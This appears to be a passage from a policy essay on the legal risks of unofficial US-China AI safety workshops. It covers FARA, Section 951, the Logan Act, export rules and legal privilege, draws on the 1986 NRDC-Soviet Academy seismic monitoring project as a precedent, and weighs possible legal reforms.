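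The professor and the engineer need approval from their own institutions. Their employers can check slides against secrecy and export rules, confirm that the speakers may travel and, for a workshop in China, complete the police filing that a foreign non-profit needs. Approval can take months, may allow the speakers to say very little, and does not bind the Ministry of State Security.

Approval from the professor's home government can also create a problem in the United States. Permission to travel is harmless, but if a ministry attaches instructions, the paperwork becomes evidence under Section 951 that the professor is acting at the government's direction. The professor has good reason to ask only for permission, though refusing instructions may not be easy.

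### A meeting in a third country

Holding the workshop in Singapore would protect the Americans from detention in China and the Chinese participants from questioning at an American airport. It would also avoid China's law on foreign non-profits. The meeting itself, like the one in Beijing, would fall outside FARA and Section 951.

Meeting in a third country helps most when participants mainly fear arrest on the other side's territory. The Logan Act, Chinese secrecy law and both countries' export rules would still apply, so it helps least for a Chinese engineer whose legal risk is at home, and who may need permission to leave China. The host country also has its own laws and may cooperate with one of the two governments, as Canada did in the case of Meng Wanzhou.

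### Lawyers and the Chatham House Rule

A lawyer can check the agenda and papers against most of these laws. The fee would be minor for a large company but might be noticeable for a small non-profit. Honest reliance on legal advice also helps to show that someone did not wilfully break FARA or the export rules. Such reliance is less useful against a Section 951 charge or a civil export penalty, because neither depends on wilfulness.

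A court will not normally make people reveal what they told a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. This protection, called privilege, covers the advice but not the underlying facts, so an investigator can ask what the lab researcher told the engineer, but not what the researcher's lawyer said about the slides.

Participants have no similar privilege for what they say to each other. American courts protect a few relationships, including those with lawyers, spouses, clergy and psychotherapists. Otherwise people must give evidence when a court orders it, even if they promised secrecy. The Supreme Court refused in 1972 to excuse reporters from telling grand juries about their confidential sources, and in 1990 it refused to create a privilege for universities' confidential peer reviews. The Chatham House Rule is a weaker promise of secrecy than those in either case, because it lets everyone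 repeat what they heard.

The closest case concerns an oral history project at Boston College. Researchers had promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland, in good faith, that their interviews would stay sealed until the interviewees died. British police investigating a murder asked for the tapes, and the US government issued subpoenas on their behalf. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Boston rejected the researchers' attempt to block the subpoenas, and the police obtained interviews from the project.

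Some official requests are voluntary. Jennifer Gellie, then head of the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, explained in *The Proposed New FARA Regulations, with DOJ Official Jennifer Gellie* (Anderson, Van Grack and colleagues, 2025) that the FARA Unit sends letters of inquiry, which people may answer as fully as they like. If someone seems to be breaking the law knowingly, prosecutors skip the letter and use grand jury subpoenas, and the person may not know about the investigation for some time. Registering also means giving up some privacy, because registrants must let the department inspect their records.

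In the United States, a participant who receives a subpoena can ask a court to narrow it, or refuse to give answers that would incriminate them. In China, they would have no right to refuse. The convenor should warn participants of this at the start. The convenor should also decide before the workshop which notes to keep and for how long, because destroying notes once an investigation seems likely can be a crime.

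### The 1986 agreement on nuclear test monitoring

The best precedent for a risky technical exchange between rivals is the May 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They planned to put seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites, and NRDC wanted to show that seismologists could verify a test ban. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended testing in 1985, but the Reagan administration would not join him and argued that nobody could verify a ban.

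Thomas Cochran, the physicist who led the project, described its origins in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026). Before going to Moscow, he and NRDC's chairman, the lawyer Adrian DeWind, briefed Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead. Whitehead then sent DeWind a short letter that asked him to keep US policy in mind but did not tell him to stay home. They took the letter as permission to go. On the evening they signed the agreement, DeWind explained it to the New York Times bureau chief in Moscow, so nobody could easily accuse the group of acting in secret.

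NRDC got its export licence easily, in little more than a week, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). The Americans had 20 tons of equipment in Moscow by early July and opened the first station on 9 July. An AI researcher should not expect a licence as quickly, because BIS has become slower and because, unlike a seismometer, an explanation of why a model passed a test has no specifications for officials to look up.

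Soviet officials were a bigger obstacle. The American team learned on arrival that it did not have permission to travel to the test site area. A Soviet geophysicist drafted a memorandum in which both sides agreed that recording weapons tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research", and the authorities let the team travel. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, an officer flew to each station before every explosion to seal the instruments. In the following weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran thought the project could survive this, since its main purpose was to detect secret tests, and NRDC now received advance notice of the announced ones.

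His accounts differ on how much approval the Soviet side had. In 1987 he said that Evgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice president, had government approval for the basic idea before signing. In 2026 he said that Velikhov had invited the Americans before getting all the permissions he needed, and never got them all. Both could be true if Gorbachev's circle had approved the idea but not every step. As Gorbachev's science adviser, Velikhov could take a risk that the professor at the Beijing workshop could not.

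Washington caused trouble mainly over visas. In June 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* cited a report that Moscow would admit the Americans even if the United States refused to admit Soviet scientists. When NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists that September, the administration delayed their visas until after their planned departure. It then barred them from the proposed Nevada sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring large tests. The Soviets refused because they thought this would help the administration reopen an existing treaty. They got seven-day visas without access to the sites, and the two teams chose the locations in California from slides, maps and rock samples.

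Cochran recalled in *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1995) that the dispute ended after NRDC threatened to sue and Congress changed the law slightly. Soviet scientists later visited Nevada.

NRDC also kept talking to its opponents. Its staff met Richard Perle, the Assistant Secretary of Defense, who had publicly criticised the project, and the group offered to hand the project over to the US government. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, far more than most unofficial dialogues cost. The government eventually funded the work through legislation drafted by an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy.

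This project was a more obvious target for prosecution under the Logan Act than any AI workshop. Private citizens had signed an agreement with a Soviet state body to undermine the administration's main argument against a test ban. NRDC says the project also helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote for a one-year halt to most American tests, though the measure did not become law. Cochran's accounts do not mention any threat of prosecution.

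AI researchers could copy the memorandum most directly. It explicitly excluded from the project the most sensitive thing the scientists might have learned. An agreement on testing AI agents could similarly exclude military models, chip counts and the details of any software flaw. The researchers would lose some useful information, as the seismologists did, but officials on both sides could see what the agreement didn't cover.

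### Repealing or narrowing the Logan Act

In May 2020 the Republican congressman Guy Reschenthaler introduced a bill to repeal the Logan Act's ban on private correspondence with foreign governments. Jim Jordan, Devin Nunes and three other Republicans were original cosponsors. According to his office's *Reschenthaler Introduces Bill to Repeal Archaic Logan Act* (2020), he introduced it because of the FBI's treatment of Michael Flynn, whom he thought officials had used the law to entrap. He was not motivated by unofficial dialogues. The bill failed, as earlier attempts had, and nobody appears to have introduced another version since.

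The objection to repealing the Logan Act is that a citizen could then freely advise Beijing to reject an American offer and wait for the next president. FARA and Section 951 would not cover someone who did this on their own initiative. Congress could instead limit the ban to people who claim to speak for the United States or try to bargain on its behalf. That would protect almost everything said at the workshop. But prosecutors do not use the Act, so the change would have little practical effect beyond removing an accusation that politicians can make.

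### Removing "request" from FARA

Congress could also limit FARA to people who act under a foreign principal's direction or control. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union sought a similar limit when they asked the court in Sue Mi Terry's case to read the law narrowly. The Justice Department cannot amend the statute, and its pending rule would mainly change the exemptions. In August 2026, FARA.us noted that the department had not said when it would decide on that rule.

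This reform could open a route for covert influence. A foreign intelligence service rarely needs to give orders to a friendly expert, and if requests did not count, it would have a strong reason to ask for favours instead of signing contracts. Adopting Britain's stricter test for requests would be a compromise.

Deleting "request" might also achieve less than its supporters hope. In the October 2024 case about the conference, the department relied on a regulation under which a contract can amount to control. In the atrocity-crimes case, it found control in an agreement to provide training and information. Both non-profits would probably have had to register even without "request" in the law, so Congress would need to define "control" as well.

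### A licence exception for AI safety

BIS grants standing permissions, called licence exceptions, for exports that meet set conditions. An exception for AI safety could cover accounts of accidents and unpublished methods for testing whether a model evades human control, while excluding model weights, chip designs and instructions for weapons. Participants could register the meeting beforehand and keep a record of what they shared. To let them share this material with people at organisations on the Entity List, the exception would have to mention the list explicitly, because the usual exceptions do not apply to those organisations.

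Critics could object that, under a broad exception, companies would label all sorts of research "safety", and that some of it would make Chinese military systems more reliable. This objection is strong, especially if the exception includes the Entity List. It is weaker against a safe harbour for honest mistakes, under which BIS would not penalise someone who disclosed a minor technical detail in conversation and reported it promptly. BIS already treats companies more leniently when they report themselves. A safe harbour would promise that leniency to individuals in advance, although a dishonest participant could try to use it to excuse a deliberate leak.

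A more modest reform has support from both parties. In April 2026 Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa introduced a bill that would give BIS 90 days to decide licence applications and would order an audit of its reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The deadline would help anyone planning a workshop know when to apply. But officials who run out of time can refuse an application, so a firm deadline could produce faster rejections.

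### An official umbrella for unofficial exchanges

The two governments could also use the new US-China AI dialogue to agree on a list of unofficial meetings they both welcome and promise visas for the people attending them. A precedent is the January 1958 US-Soviet agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. At Soviet insistence, it provided for a programme between the two countries' science academies, which the academies set up the following year, according to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

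Such a clause would remove much of the risk under the Logan Act and make it harder for a Chinese university to cancel out of nervousness. It would not by itself authorize participants to share controlled technology or secrets. Governments would lose some of the deniability that makes unofficial talks useful to them, and they would probably want a say in who attends.
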